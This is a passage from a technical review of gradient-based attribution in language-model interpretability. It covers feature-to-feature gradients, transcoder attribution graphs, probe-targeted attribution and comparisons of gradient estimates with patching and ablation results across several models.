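The clearest failure was on the 't feature. In the map, the feature appeared to depend almost entirely on the current token. On one example, all the tokens except the start-of-prompt marker contributed a total of only 0.34 through attention, excluding the attention layer's bias. But replacing the attention layer's output with its output from a prompt on which the feature was off changed the feature's activation by 1.12, over three times as much.

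They concluded that linearisation had been misleading and suggested that the resample ablation had picked up nonlinear effects in the MLP. Anyone relying on the map would have wrongly left attention out of the explanation of this feature.

It is less certain that nonlinearity caused the gap. The 0.34 leaves out the starting marker and the bias, whereas the ablation replaced the entire output of the attention layer. The two numbers also have different baselines, zero for the map and another prompt's attention output for the ablation, so they could differ this much even in a linear model. Multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two attention outputs would have separated the explanations, because any remaining gap would have to come from nonlinearity. The same feature's scores agreed well with zero ablation when the gradient included LayerNorm, so the difference in baselines may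 well explain the gap.

### Predicting tokens that nobody had looked for

The team also tested highly ranked tokens from several de-embedding lists, either in a prompt or by patching a single path.

| Feature and route | Highly ranked token | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket, direct | ह, a Hindi character | The feature fired, though less than on (' |
| Bracket, through head 3 | "Illustration" | No apparent effect in the first prompts tried |
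| "it is", through head 1 | "stitial" and "undes" | 1.52 and 1.63 before "it is", against 1.39 for "then" |
| Dictionary, direct | "corro" | The activation rose by 0.11 |
| Dictionary, direct | "VERY" | The activation rose at first, then fell again |
| Dictionary, through head 2 | "Î" | No activation, against 4.54 for the usual token |

The Hindi character is the method's best result, because the gradient predicted a response that the usual way of inspecting features had missed. The bracket feature had seemed to respond to a single token, and nothing in its top activating examples pointed to Hindi. Similar embeddings alone don't explain the response, since other tokens have embeddings closer to that of (' and don't activate the feature. The team weren't sure whether to call the character an adversarial input or a second thing that the feature really detects.

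The "VERY" example shows the opposite outcome. The dictionary feature normally responds to a quotation mark. The team changed only what the second MLP read directly from the embedding, moving it gradually from the quotation mark toward "VERY". The feature's activation rose for small steps, as the gradient predicted, then levelled off and fell closer to "VERY". The team's intuition was that token embeddings form a discrete set, so a model never receives a vector halfway between the two, and its behaviour there may mean little.

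Both "VERY" and "corro" came from a gradient averaged over the 100 most activating examples. Averaging didn't remove the odd tokens, and the quotation mark itself ranked only 87th out of about 48,000, compared with 159th for the gradient on a single example. The averaged and single-example lists shared 119 of their top 200 tokens. When the path ran through both MLPs, each linearised, the top tokens were mostly other ways of introducing a value, such as `="`. This list was easier to understand, perhaps because the model mainly uses this path, even though more nonlinear layers should mean more error.

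A wrong suggestion costs one forward pass to rule out, so a list with several misses can still save work.

### Connections between features in GPT-2 small

With two layers, the gradient can also connect features to other features. The dictionary feature's virtual weights were dense. In the first autoencoder, 512 features, about 3% of the dictionary, had weights more than two standard deviations from the mean. A bell-shaped distribution would produce about the same share, so no small group of features stood out as the source.

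In a later project, researchers tried to build complete explanations from such connections in GPT-2 small. They replicated a published method that starts from the prediction loss. The method scores each feature by its activation times its gradient and keeps the highest-scoring features in every sublayer. It then scores each connection between two of these features by how much the earlier one contributes through the later one, subtracting any contribution that passes through features in between.

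In a first check, the method recovered a structure that the researchers already knew from ablation, a feature for words starting with C that persists through the layers on the prompt "Copyright (C". But the explanations were disappointing. On five prompts, the researchers looked at which tokens the top feature just before the output promoted. These tokens matched the model's prediction on two prompts, with closing parentheses after "Copyright (C" and "question" after "To be or not to be, that is the". On a line from a song, the top feature was related to code.

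They then traced the connections back from each of the two good features and listed the strongest source in each of three earlier sublayers. In both cases, two of the three sources had no clear meaning and the third promoted casual exclamations. Two of the sources were the same for both targets, even though a closing parenthesis and the word "question" have little in common. The researchers concluded that the local approximations of ordinary sparse autoencoders can't be chained into full explanations.

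Their negative result is evidence that a graph of gradients is hard to read as an algorithm. It is much weaker evidence that the gradients were wrong, because the researchers judged the connections by whether a person could make sense of them. A source with no clear meaning may be a true cause that the autoencoder represents badly. It may also act through later layers, in which case the tokens it promotes directly are a poor guide to its effect. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda) attributes much of the difficulty to autoencoder features that combine very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and replaces the MLP with a sparse model.

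### Feature-to-feature derivatives at scale

A much larger test gave a far better result, under easier conditions. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained two autoencoders together, one on the input of an MLP and one on its output. They penalized the derivatives between the two sets of features so that each output feature would depend on few input features. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, they then lowered one active input feature by 1, a large step given a median activation of 2.5, and compared the change in an active output feature with the derivative. The two had nearly the same magnitude for 97.7% of 10 million pairs.

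They also traced how output features vary over the full range of an input feature's values. Of 10,000 such curves, 88% were straight lines and 10% were shaped like a JumpReLU. Most of the remaining 2% were close to straight.

These figures don't measure the accuracy of gradient maps in general, because the penalty drives many derivatives toward zero, and a pair with no connection counts as a match when both numbers are tiny. Farnik and colleagues report that straight-line relationships are noticeably less common with ordinary autoencoders. The test also covers only a single GELU MLP, without attention or normalisation, and changes one source at a time. Within those limits, the result is good evidence that one feature's contribution to another can be close to linear across one MLP, even though the MLP as a whole is nonlinear.

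In about 2.5% of the pairs, the derivative was near zero but the output feature changed a lot. The curves for these pairs typically jump near the current value. A GELU MLP is continuous, so the jumps must come from a top-k step, most likely the one that decides whether the output feature stays active. Using that feature's pre-activation as the target should remove most of these errors.

### Targets in larger models

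Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, traced a gradient back through more layers. Their target was a direction in layer 15 of Gemma-2-2b-it, a chat model with about two billion parameters. Adding this direction makes the model refuse requests, and removing it stops refusals. They computed the target's gradient with respect to the activations at layer 5, then looked for autoencoder features whose decoder directions aligned with this gradient.

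The test prompts were three harmless requests that the model normally granted. The top features mostly represented harmful readings of the request, such as a sexual reading of a question about hugging. Adding one of these features on the prompt's tokens made the model refuse and cite the corresponding concern. On the hugging prompt, the top features also raised the target more than randomly chosen features did. The effect peaked at steering strengths between 10 and 30, around the highest activations these features normally reach, whereas a linear estimate would keep rising.

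The researchers called their prompts "very cherry-picked" when asked about them. They had written requests close to the border between compliance and refusal, and they didn't expect the gradient to give interpretable features farther from it. This dependence on the prompt resembles what the sprint found in toy models, although here the prompts that work well are those where a small change can alter the outcome. The ranking also left out the features' activations, so it measures the target's sensitivity to each feature but doesn't show which features produced the target's current value.

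Other work compares gradients with correlations for finding features to steer. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) used the score of a linear probe on the final layer as its target. At similar steering strengths, features with the highest gradient × activation generally moved the probe's log-odds much more than features chosen because their activations correlated with the concept, though they were slightly less specific to the concept. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found that gradients closely tracked the response to small steering steps and predicted the effects of ablating single features substantially better than probe coefficients did. Both results favour gradients for choosing what to intervene on, but correlation is a weak baseline because it doesn't measure causal effects.

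The largest model in these tests is the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the map used there was the simplest, a direct effect computed from the weights. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added a concept's vector to the model's residual stream and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They found a feature in layer 45 that promotes the answer "No", and they searched for earlier features that suppress that feature. The criteria were a negative virtual weight from the earlier feature to the later one and correlations with the injection strength and the model's answers.

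Resetting all the selected features to their values without an injection raised the target from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six concepts. Resetting features with only weak weights to the target left it near its starting level. This confirms that the selected features together suppress the target, as predicted from their weights. But hundreds of thousands of features met the criteria, so the experiment gives little information about the accuracy of any single weight.

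## Freezing the nonlinearities: transcoders and attribution graphs

A gradient that passes back through an MLP depends on which of its thousands of neurons are active. To avoid this when tracing contributions, researchers replace the MLP with a transcoder, a sparse model that learns to predict the MLP's output from its input. Each step of the trace then runs from one transcoder feature to another, and the parts of the network between them are linear as long as the attention weights and normalisation denominators stay constant.

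### A sparse substitute for the MLP

A sparse autoencoder's features describe what the model represents at one point, and connecting them across an MLP still takes a gradient through every neuron in between. A transcoder's features connect the two sides of the MLP. For an MLP input x,

a_i = ReLU(e_i · x + b_i)

MLP(x) ≈ the sum of a_i f_i over all features + a bias

Feature i reads the input along its encoder direction e_i and adds its decoder vector f_i to the output. Dunefsky and colleagues used such features to build attribution graphs for individual prompts, with active features as nodes and linear contributions as edges.

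*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to cross-layer transcoders. Each cross-layer feature reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and every later one. This shortens the explanations. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1.

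Training the transcoders takes a lot of compute, but it only has to be done once per model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 takes about 3,800 hours on an H100 GPU.

The largest transcoder trained for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%. When transcoders replaced all the MLPs in the research model, its most likely next token matched the original model's on half of the test prompts, which were prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. Because the substitute disagrees with the model so often, it needs a correction before it can explain what the model did on a particular prompt.

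### Making the substitute exact on one prompt

The correction produces a local replacement model, which Ameisen and colleagues build separately for each prompt:

1. Run the original model and store its attention weights, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs.
2. Replace each MLP with the transcoder's features.
3. At each layer and token position, add the difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's reconstruction. This error term is a constant vector.
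4. Keep the attention weights and denominators at their stored values.

On this prompt, every activation and output now equals the original's. The only nonlinearities left are the thresholds of the features themselves.

Attributions come from a backward pass through the original model with stop-gradients on the MLP outputs, attention weights and normalisation denominators. The gradient then flows only along the residual stream and through the values of the attention heads. It therefore measures a direct effect, meaning one that doesn't pass through any intermediate MLP.

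### The weight of an edge

A target feature t with encoder direction e_t, bias b_t and input vector x_t has pre-activation h_t = e_t · x_t + b_t.

With attention and normalisation fixed, any vector v that an earlier component writes into the residual stream reaches the target as Jv, where J is the frozen Jacobian. J is the sum over all routes from where v is written to where the target reads it. Each route runs along the residual stream and may pass through attention heads, each of which multiplies the vector by its OV matrix and the stored attention weight.

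Apart from constant biases, only token embeddings and MLP outputs enter the stream from outside these routes. Each MLP output is the sum of its features' contributions a_s f_s, an error term and a bias. Substituting this into h_t gives

h_t = the sum of a_s (e_t · J f_s) over earlier features + the same products for embeddings and error terms + a constant

where J depends on the source's layer and position. Each term in the first sum is the weight of one edge:

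A(s→t) = a_s × (f_s · Jᵀe_t)

This is gradient × activation for a particular choice of sources and stop-gradients. The vector Jᵀe_t is the gradient g of the earlier sections, and f_s · g is the virtual weight from s to t. One backward pass from h_t gives every edge into t. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so its edge sums these products over the layers below the target.

On "red car", the toy transformer's MLP receives (4, 1) and outputs (0, 2). Suppose we replace it with a transcoder that has a single feature, with encoder direction (1, −2), bias −0.5 and decoder vector (0, 1). The feature's activation is 4 − 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the transcoder outputs (0, 1.5), and adding the error term (0, 0.5) gives the MLP's output.

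| Source | Edge to the transcoder feature | Edge to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of "red" | 2 | 2 |
| Embedding of "car" | 0 | 3 |
| Transcoder feature | | 1.5 |
| Error term | | 0.5 |
| Bias | −0.5 | −2 |
| Sum | 1.5 | 5 |

Each sum equals the corresponding pre-activation. "Red" also raises the target indirectly, by adding 2 to the transcoder feature. In a graph, this indirect influence appears as a path of two edges, whereas a full gradient would merge it with the direct influence.

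### From millions of edges to a readable graph

Building a complete graph takes one backward pass for every active feature, and the graph can have millions of edges even on a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune it. They take the absolute values of the edges into each node and rescale them to sum to 1. If A is the matrix of rescaled values, then A + A² + A³ + … adds up the strengths of paths of every length between two nodes. They keep the nodes with the most influence on the output. With the default settings, they remove about nine tenths of the nodes, and their measure of how much the graph explains falls by about 20%.

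Influence scores have no sign and ignore cancellation. A feature with incoming edges of 10 and −9 has a net input of 1, but the two sources get 53% and 47% of the influence on it. This is a sensible way to avoid discarding large opposing causes, but it means an influence score, unlike an edge, doesn't predict which way the target will move.

The pruned graphs can show, in recognisable steps, how a model does a task. For example, the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" lead to features that promote the letters D, A and G in the right positions, and these lead to features that promote "DAG". The researchers grouped similar features by hand to make these steps visible.

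Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made the method available for popular open-weights models. Its library, *circuit-tracer*, computes the direct effect of every active feature, error term and input token on every other feature and output score.

### Weights that hold for every prompt

The part of a virtual weight that runs along the residual stream without passing through an attention head is the same on every prompt, which suggests reading those connections directly from the weights.

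The difficulty is interference. Millions of features share one stream, so nearly every pair has some weight between them, even if the two are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues checked a sample of features on about 150 million tokens and found that many of the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, connected features that were never active together. Such weights have no effect on the model's normal behaviour.

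Multiplying each virtual weight by the source's average activation, with more weight given to tokens on which the target is strongly active, reduces interference. With this correction, many more of the top connections for a feature that promotes names of games made sense. But it inflates some tiny weights between features that are often active together. It also handles inhibition badly, because a feature that reliably suppresses another will rarely be active alongside it.

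### An exact sum is easy to get

The edges into a feature would add up to its pre-activation even with an untrained transcoder. If the toy transcoder reconstructed nothing, the error term would be the whole MLP output, (0, 2). The edges to the target would be 2, 3 and 2, and subtracting the bias of 2 would still give 5. The sum checks only that the edges were computed correctly, so it provides no evidence that the features explain anything.

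The share of influence that starts at error terms is more informative, because an error term has no incoming edges and the trace ends there. In the graph for "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the figure was 37%. In another case, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware in which some of the text was written in scrambled letters. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not find out what had activated the refusal features.

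A local replacement model that is exact on one prompt also may not stay exact under an intervention. Suppose we replace "red" with "old" in the toy example, which lowers the true target from 5 to 3. Following the edges linearly lowers the transcoder feature by 3 and the target from 5 to 2. Rerunning the local replacement model instead applies the feature's ReLU, which stops the feature at zero, and gives a target of 3.5. The remaining gap of 0.5 comes from the error term, which keeps its value from "red car". On "old car" it should be zero, because both the MLP and the transcoder output zero.

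Both predictions are more accurate than the full gradient's, which was a fall of 4. That depends on the transcoder chosen for the example, but the reason for the difference between 2 and 3.5 is general. The graph moves the nonlinearity from the MLP's neurons to the features' thresholds, and the edges alone don't include those thresholds.

### What the thresholds compute

Addition of small numbers shows how much the thresholds matter. A feature's pre-activation is a sum of its inputs, so here it is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. Suppose a feature is meant to detect that the sum is 5, and it turns on for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its pre-activations on these two problems have the same total as its pre-activations on 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so if its threshold is zero, it must also turn on for at least one of the second pair.

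So no feature can detect a sum in a single step. Ameisen and colleagues found intermediate features that work like entries in a lookup table, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Several of these feed a feature for sums ending in 5. Each edge is linear, and the addition comes from which features reach their thresholds.

An attribution graph shows only the features that are active on the prompt. In Haiku, features for declining to answer are on by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan therefore requires explaining why the declining features are off, but inactive features have no nodes. The researchers found them by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, "Michael Batkin", and including features active on either prompt. A researcher who already suspects that an inactive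 feature matters can add it to the graph as a target, since its pre-activation has incoming edges like any other feature's. Choosing which features to add is hard because there are tens of millions of candidates.

Because attention is frozen, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attends where it does. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to features on the correct option. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information affected the answer by directing attention. QK attribution, described in the section on attention, is a later attempt to fill this gap.

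### Whether the transcoder computes what the MLP does

A transcoder could match an MLP's outputs on ordinary text but compute them differently. In the Copenhagen example, when each layer has its own transcoder, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The shorter cross-layer graph doesn't contain this reinforcement. If the reinforcement happens in the model, the cross-layer graph is wrong about the mechanism, even though its output is right.

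Researchers check an attribution graph by intervening in the original model. In the standard intervention in *Circuit Tracing*, they choose a range of layers and compute in advance what the MLP outputs there would be with a feature changed. They then fix the outputs at those values and run the original model from the end of the range. They keep the attention patterns from the unchanged prompt, so these tests don't cover effects that the feature has by changing those patterns.

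Some of the agreement is automatic. If the graph has an edge from A to B, suppressing A removes its decoder vectors from the stream, and B reads the stream through the same fixed weights that defined the edge. Ameisen and colleagues point out that testing B's response to suppressing A is nearly certain to succeed. Testing a chain from A through B to C is better, because the effect on C depends on how the original MLPs respond to the change.

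They ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the relative change in later features. A feature's influence score on another feature had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Influence predicted effects on the output better than direct edges alone, and both predicted them better than the feature's activation. These results are good evidence for using the graphs to decide what to investigate. They are weaker evidence for individual edge weights, since the scores and effects are unsigned and some of the direct effects were bound to agree with the scores.

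In a more demanding test, the researchers perturbed the original model and the local replacement model in the same way and compared the resulting changes in all later activations. One layer after the intervention, the two models' changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If that error is relative to the original model's change, a cosine of 0.8 alone implies an error of at least 0.36, so nearly all of the initial disagreement is in direction. The errors grow over further layers: the direction gets gradually worse, and the size can become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. The researchers suspect that this happens because the normalisation denominators are frozen, whereas in the original model they would have limited the changes.

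### How the case studies used interventions

The case studies look more favourable than these averages, partly because of how the researchers ran them. They usually changed whole groups of features at once and chose the range of layers with the largest effect. Setting features to zero was often too weak to change the output, so they set them to negative multiples of their original values. In the acronym example, reversing the single feature that promotes the letter A had only a minor effect on the output, but doing so at five times the strength had a clear effect. The researchers attribute the need for large changes to mechanisms that their features capture incompletely.

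For "36+59=", Haiku's graph has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit path and left the size paths mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly showed which features belong to which path, but it didn't predict the exact answer.

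Together, these checks support claims about which groups of features affect which others over a few layers. They don't show that a small difference between two edge weights reflects a difference in causal effect, and claims about long paths are less certain than claims about short ones.

### A probe direction as the target

Most attribution graphs explain an output token, but the derivation works for any direction that reads the residual stream. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) replace the encoder direction e_t with a probe direction and call the method Concept-Targeted Attribution. It is meant to explain concepts that the model detects but doesn't mention, such as the toxicity of a quotation in a neutral report.

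For each concept, the direction is the difference between the model's average activations on positive and negative examples. Palit and colleagues chose a layer by looking for the steepest rise in the probe score, on the reasoning that the model is building the concept there, whereas later layers may only carry it along. They then built two pruned graphs for each prompt, one for the probe score and one for the next token, and ablated the features that appeared in only one graph or in both. On Gemma-2-2B, they measured these averages:

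| Features ablated | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the next-token graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, about 190 features account for much of the score without affecting the model's next token, so a graph for the next token would have missed them. Truthfulness depends more on features that appear in both the graph for the score and the graph for the next token.

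Palit and colleagues conclude that a model's detection of a concept and its choice of words rely on separable mechanisms. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. They did not ablate a random set of equally many active features, so it isn't clear how unusual a 100% change in the next token is when about 350 features are removed. Features in layers after the probe can't affect its score, so part of the separation is automatic. Removing a feature that writes directly along the probe direction will also lower the score whether or not the rest of the graph is right.

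On Llama-3.2-1B, removing the about 11 features found only in the truthfulness score's graph left the score at 0.11. This is weak evidence about the method, because the target direction barely tracked truthfulness. The probe classified only 55.2% of statements correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The result does show that the method can produce a graph for a direction with almost no meaning, so the probe's accuracy is worth checking first.

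Other results are harder to reconcile with the maps. The sentiment score on Llama went from −0.47 to +2.40 after the same kind of ablation. Palit and colleagues describe this as a correct reduction in magnitude, but the score changed sign and its magnitude grew about fivefold. Removing the features shared by both toxicity graphs on Llama raised the toxicity score from 0.43 to 0.67. Both rises are possible even in an exact linear account, if the removed contributions were negative on balance and had been offsetting positive ones elsewhere. Comparing the sum of the removed edges with the measured change would settle whether this happened, but the experiments test only whether a selected set of features matters, not whether individual edge weights are the right size.

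The feature labels also need caution. One first-layer feature was among the best predictors of the toxicity score, and the researchers describe it as firing on expletives and slurs. The same feature was active on 87 of 100 prompts from film reviews, both positive and negative, where they describe it as marking the style of reviews. At least one description must be incomplete. Because edges are measured against a zero baseline, a feature like this one that is equally active on praise and criticism can have a large edge to the sentiment score without explaining why one review scores higher than another.

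### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

A transcoder adds a new network to the explanation. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) avoid this by decomposing the model's own weights. Their method is a successor to the attribution-based one discussed in the section on ReLU gates. They write each weight matrix as a sum of matrices, called subcomponents, that each read the input along one direction and write to the output along another. They train the subcomponents with the goal that only a few matter on any input and the rest can be removed in any combination, even one chosen by an adversary, without changing the model's output.

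They applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and used gradient attributions to connect the subcomponents into graphs. The original neurons stay in place, so an edge from a subcomponent of an MLP's first matrix to one of its second matrix crosses the activation function. This makes the edge a local estimate, subject to all the gate problems that a transcoder graph moves elsewhere.

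On the text "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. The two largest direct attributions to ">" came from subcomponents in the MLPs of layers 2 and 3. Ablating either one in the original model lowered the probability to 0.158 or 0.243, and ablating both lowered it to 0.046, so the largest attributions did identify subcomponents that mattered. But a subcomponent in the attention output of layer 3 also had very high attributions to many later nodes, and ablating it ruined the prediction. The researchers think it mainly sets the typical size of the activations. When they kept it and ablated the graph's other subcomponents in that layer's attention output, the probability only fell to 0.498. A subcomponent can thus have high attributions because the whole network relies on it, even if it has no particular connection to brackets.

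The size of the graph depended heavily on the test used for pruning. A graph of 14 subcomponents predicted ">" when the researchers switched off everything outside it, but failed completely when an adversary could choose how much of the discarded subcomponents to leave on. Pruning with an adversary left 162 subcomponents in the graph for a similar prediction, which came after "u" instead of "v". A graph can look sufficient only because the test prevents the omitted subcomponents from interfering.

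### Influence and function

Bushnaq and colleagues use these graphs but argue that explaining one isn't the same as explaining the computation, and that a full explanation should be an algorithm that someone could run in place of the network. An attribution graph records how strongly one node influenced another on a given input, but not the function that connects them, and nobody can compute the model's output from the graph alone.

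The plain sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 and the AND gate ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), both from the earlier discussion of gates, have identical graphs at x₁ = x₂ = 1. Both functions equal 1 there, with an attribution of 1 from each source and −1 from the bias. Even exact edge weights therefore can't distinguish them, although at x₁ = x₂ = 0 the sum is −1 and the AND gate is 0.

The objection applies less to a local replacement model than to the graph drawn from it. The replacement model keeps the features' thresholds, so it distinguishes these two functions, and researchers can rerun it after changing an activation. But its attention patterns, normalization denominators and error terms come from a single run of the original model, so it works for one prompt and becomes less reliable the further an intervention moves activations from their values in that run.

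To learn what subcomponents compute, and not only what they influence, Bushnaq and colleagues want to study how they interact at each nonlinearity. In the worst case, the effect of one subcomponent on a neuron's output would depend on all the others that feed the same neuron, and the interactions would have no short description. Their preliminary analysis suggests that the interactions tend to be simpler than that. They speculate that this is because training rewards decompositions in which many subcomponents can be removed without changing the output, which would be hard if many of them interacted. They describe the result as encouraging but far from definitive, and it comes from one small model.

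## Agreement with interventions when the target is the model's output

Most large comparisons between gradients and interventions use an output score as the target, usually the difference between the model's scores for a correct and an incorrect token. These comparisons cover more kinds of model and much larger changes than the tests on internal features do.

### What carries over to an internal target

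For both output and internal targets, the estimate is the gradient multiplied by the change in the source. A difference between two token scores is also a projection onto a direction, applied to the normalised residual stream after the last layer. An internal target is usually closer to the source than the output is, so the change passes through fewer nonlinear layers. Fewer components can also compensate for a removed source before its effect reaches the target. The estimate should therefore usually agree with interventions at least as well for an internal target as for an output.

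This is an inference from how the estimate works, not a measured result. It can fail when the source is many layers before the target, or when a feature responds more abruptly than the output does.

Researchers also use attribution patching when the target is an internal feature instead of the model's output. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) applied it to sparse-autoencoder features in a multimodal model to find the attention heads that contribute to each feature. The paper computed the scores with the gradient from the clean run and again with the gradient from the corrupted run, and both versions picked out largely the same heads. This agreement suggests that curvature between the runs had little effect on which heads were picked, but both gradients can be wrong in the same way. At the two flat ends of a softmax, for example, both are near zero even though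 the output changes in between.

Some failures come from the output metric and may not occur with an internal target. KL divergence, for example, measures how far the model's predicted probabilities have moved from those of the untouched run. It is at its minimum of zero on that run, so its gradient there is zero, and the estimated effect of every source is zero too.

A training loss can cause a milder version of this problem. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) used attribution patching to predict the effects of mean ablation, but the estimates correlated negatively with those effects in three of five training seeds. The highest correlation in any seed was 0.585. The paper's explanation is that the loss gradient on a batch is small and mostly noise near the end of training. Training doesn't minimise the projection onto a feature direction, so there is no similar reason to expect the projection's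 gradient to be small.

### A weak correlation and a good circuit

In an early test, reported in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy scored every connection between components in a small attention-only model that completes Python docstrings. The gradient estimates correlated weakly with the effects of patching, and a straight line through the points accounted for only 27% of the variation (R² = 0.27). This is puzzling because the model has no MLPs, so ReLU gates played no part.

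Yet ranking connections by their gradient estimates worked well for recovering circuits, the sets of connections that earlier researchers had identified as responsible for each task. On two of three tasks, the gradient ranking separated circuit connections from the rest better than ACDC, a slower method that patches connections one at a time and removes those that have little effect. On the third task, one version of ACDC did better.

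A made-up example with six connections shows how both results can hold:

| Connection | In the circuit | True effect | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| B | Yes | 2 | 2 |
| C | Yes | 1 | 3 |
| D, E and F | No | 0 | 0 |

The estimates rank the circuit's connections in reverse order, and R² is only 0.25. But every connection in the circuit scores higher than every connection outside it, so a cutoff anywhere between 0 and 1 recovers the circuit perfectly.

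A weak correlation flattens a fitted line even when the estimates are right on average, as in the example, where the slope is 0.5. Syed and colleagues fitted a slope of 0.53 and took it as a sign that the gradient overestimates effects about twofold. If both sets of scores have the same spread, an R² of 0.27 already implies a slope of 0.52, so the slope is poor evidence of a general overestimate.

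The evidence of overestimation is stronger for the outliers. For the connection with the most extreme estimate, the researchers moved the activation gradually from its clean value to its corrupted value and recorded the output score at each step. The score rose steeply at first and then more slowly, so the initial slope overestimated the full change. The other outliers they examined behaved the same way.

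The two results are also compatible because the correlation compares the estimates with patching effects, whereas the circuit test compares them with circuits that people had found earlier. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that such circuits are imperfect. A method could match them well without approximating patching closely.

### The right neurons with the wrong sizes

In larger models, the estimates are also better at finding the important components than at measuring their effects. Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect of patching each MLP neuron in a layer of Gemma-2-9B, then measured the exact effects of the few hundred neurons with the largest estimates, a few percent of the layer. These almost always included the ten neurons with the largest true effects.

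On some tasks, getting accurate effect sizes took many more measurements. The next table gives the number of neurons that had to be measured, starting with those with the largest estimated effects, to reduce the summed error to 1% of the summed effects.

| Task | Neurons measured per layer | Share of the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | 32 | 0.2% |
| Indirect object identification | 2,416 | 17% |
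| Factual completion | 5,664 | 40% |

The errors followed patterns. In an example on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. On a single prompt, many components' errors had the same sign. In Gemma-2-9B, shifting the estimates for all unmeasured neurons by the median error of a small sample lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same running time to measure more neurons.

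A component's error also tended to recur from prompt to prompt, so averaging over prompts doesn't necessarily remove it. Zhang and colleagues corrected each attention head's average estimate by its average error on earlier prompts. This removed 75% to 79% of the error in the averages on factual completion in two Qwen models. But it raised the error by 52% on indirect object identification in one of the models, possibly because of how they had selected the heads to measure.

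The choice of sources also affects how good the agreement looks. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares integrated-gradients scores for tokens with the effects of ablating them. The correlation was lower when the researchers included every token, which they suspect is because most tokens have small scores that noise can easily reorder. A correlation over a map's highest-scoring sources therefore doesn't measure its accuracy for the rest.

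### High correlations and their limits

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, found that gradient-based scores and intervention effects were "highly correlated", but they report no correlation coefficient. They trained small transformers to forecast simulated time series, then shifted each input by one standard deviation and compared the average change in the forecast with the input's average relevance under a version of layer-wise relevance propagation. The agreement was closer when the simulated process was linear.

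These conditions were easy for gradient attribution. The shifts were moderate, and averaging over many samples reduces noise. Each simulated variable depended on only about three past values out of many more candidates, so a high correlation can come mostly from separating real causes from irrelevant inputs, as in the six-connection example. Because the sources were inputs, the result supports gradient scores in small forecasting models more than maps between internal activations.

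The same procedure can give sharply different results on two models. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied GR00T N1.7 and π0.5, which control robots using camera images and a written instruction. They altered the instruction, for example by replacing "left" with "right", and patched the outputs of attention layers in the part of each model that generates movements. The target was the squared error of the predicted movement.

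The gradient estimates had a correlation of 0.946 with patching effects in GR00T and 0.089 in π0.5. Changes to directional words caused some of the worst errors in π0.5. In several layers, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the patching effects were clearly negative and many times larger in magnitude. Excluding the directional changes raised the rank correlation from 0.10 to 0.25 but barely changed the ordinary correlation.

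The choice of metric may have contributed to the weak agreement, because squared error is flat near its minimum and both models had been fine-tuned on the benchmark the test data came from. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the same metric worked well for GR00T. The two models differ in too many ways to say which difference matters, so a correlation measured on one model can't be assumed to hold for another, even on a similar task.

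### When removing one component is the wrong test

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers and tested them on lists longer than those in training. Each model had 20 components (16 attention heads and four MLPs). Ye repeated the training with up to ten random seeds, ranked the components by a gradient score, and compared this ranking with how much accuracy fell after mean-ablating each one. The rank correlation averaged 0.72 on reversal but only 0.27 on sorting, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across seeds.

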